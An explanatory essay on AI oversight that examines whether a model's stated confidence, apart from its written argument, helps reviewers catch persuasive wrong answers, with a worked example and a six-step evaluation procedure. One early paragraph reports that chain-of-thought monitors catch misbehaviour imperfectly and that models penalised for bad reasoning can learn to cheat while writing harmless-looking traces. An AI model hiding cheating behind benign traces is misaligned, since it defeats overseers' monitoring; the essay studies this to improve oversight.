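A reviewer may also see only a summary of the reasoning trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning from its o-series and GPT-5.5 models. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop hedges and corrections. A reviewer might then see a firm argument beside "60% confident" and suspect a mismatch that the full trace would explain.

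Traces are still worth reading. In its review of recent work, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that monitors can detect misbehaviour fairly well, but not perfectly, from the traces of most frontier models. Models are least able to hide what they are doing when a task requires them to write out their reasoning. But models trained with penalties for bad reasoning in the trace can learn to cheat while writing traces that look harmless. Developers who reward a match between reasons and confidence should check for the same problem.

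### When a separate signal helps

A mismatch can be useful. If a model's stated confidence depended only on how persuasive its written argument was, it would be high even when a persuasive argument was wrong. Confidence that depends partly on something else might expose some of those errors.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and a reader finds its argument persuasive for 720 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the model states low confidence in 10% of the persuasive right answers and 50% of the persuasive wrong ones. A reader who checks every persuasive answer with low confidence would check 72 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and so find half of the persuasive errors. Checking 132 persuasive answers at random would find only about 19. If the model's confidence always matched the strength of its argument, no persuasive answer would have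 low confidence, and the reader would have none to check.

The benefit depends on one condition:

P(low confidence | wrong, persuasive) > P(low confidence | right, persuasive)

Stated confidence that is separate from the argument helps an overseer only if it also tracks correctness. A model that writes high numbers out of habit fails this condition, as does one in which a single false memory produces both a persuasive argument and high confidence.

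The closest evidence about stated confidence is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence and answer probability are partly separate signals. They correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. But stated confidence predicted correctness less well than answer probability did, and Kumaran found that the part of stated confidence that answer probability couldn't predict had almost no relation to correctness. Neither study tested the condition above, because the models in both wrote no arguments for a reader to find persuasive.

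Other signals may expose persuasive errors better. An overseer could ask the model the same question several times, or ask a different model. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues report that teams were always right when they revised an answer because both AI systems agreed. But agreement is a weak check when two systems make the same mistakes. Gor and colleagues also report that when both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct guess more than 10% of the time.

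If developers train confidence to follow the argument, they may lose some of this benefit. They could avoid that by asking the model for two numbers, one for how likely the answer is to be right and one for how well the argument supports it. Zhang and Wu's verifier usually kept accepting an answer while rejecting its flawed rationale, so a model can rate the two differently.

### A procedure for an evaluator

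Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. The claim is *licensed* if the evidence supports every link, conditionally licensed if some links are only assumed, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. The same approach works for stated confidence. The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding.

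| Step | Test | What a good result licenses | What to do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record stated confidence on several hundred questions like those in actual use. Compute ECE, AUROC and the errors caught within the review budget | Using the number to choose which answers a person checks, on questions like these | Try agreement between repeated samples |
| 2 | Compute AUROC again within each type of question | Using the number to choose between answers to similar questions | Treat it as a rating of the question type, and check some high-confidence answers at random |
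| 3 | Ask again with the same text, with a paraphrase and with irrelevant text added | Treating larger changes in later tests as real | Average several requests, or fix the format of the prompt |
| 4 | Replace right answers with plausible wrong ones | Describing the number as confidence in this particular answer | Describe it as a rating of the question |
| 5 | Replace sound reasons with flawed ones and keep the answer | Telling readers that confidence reflects flaws of this kind | Tell readers to judge the argument for themselves |
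| 6 | Show people the answer alone, with the reasons, with the number, and with both | Giving readers like these whichever version best helps them tell right from wrong | Leave out whatever makes them accept more wrong answers |

Step 5 is informative only if the model can't solve the problem without the working and can find the flaw when asked to look. Tests on activations are needed only for claims about how the network produces the number, so they come last, if at all. A bad result at step 5 doesn't cancel a good one at step 1. Steps 1 to 5 need repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

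Suppose a model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.75 within question types. The confidence falls by 25 points when the evaluator swaps in a wrong answer, but by only 2 points when the evaluator plants a flaw in the reasons, the same as after a harmless paraphrase. The evaluator can recommend using the stated confidence to choose which answers to review, but can't recommend telling customers that "90%" measures the strength of the argument. If nobody has run step 6, the evaluator can only conditionally recommend showing customers the stated confidence to help them decide.
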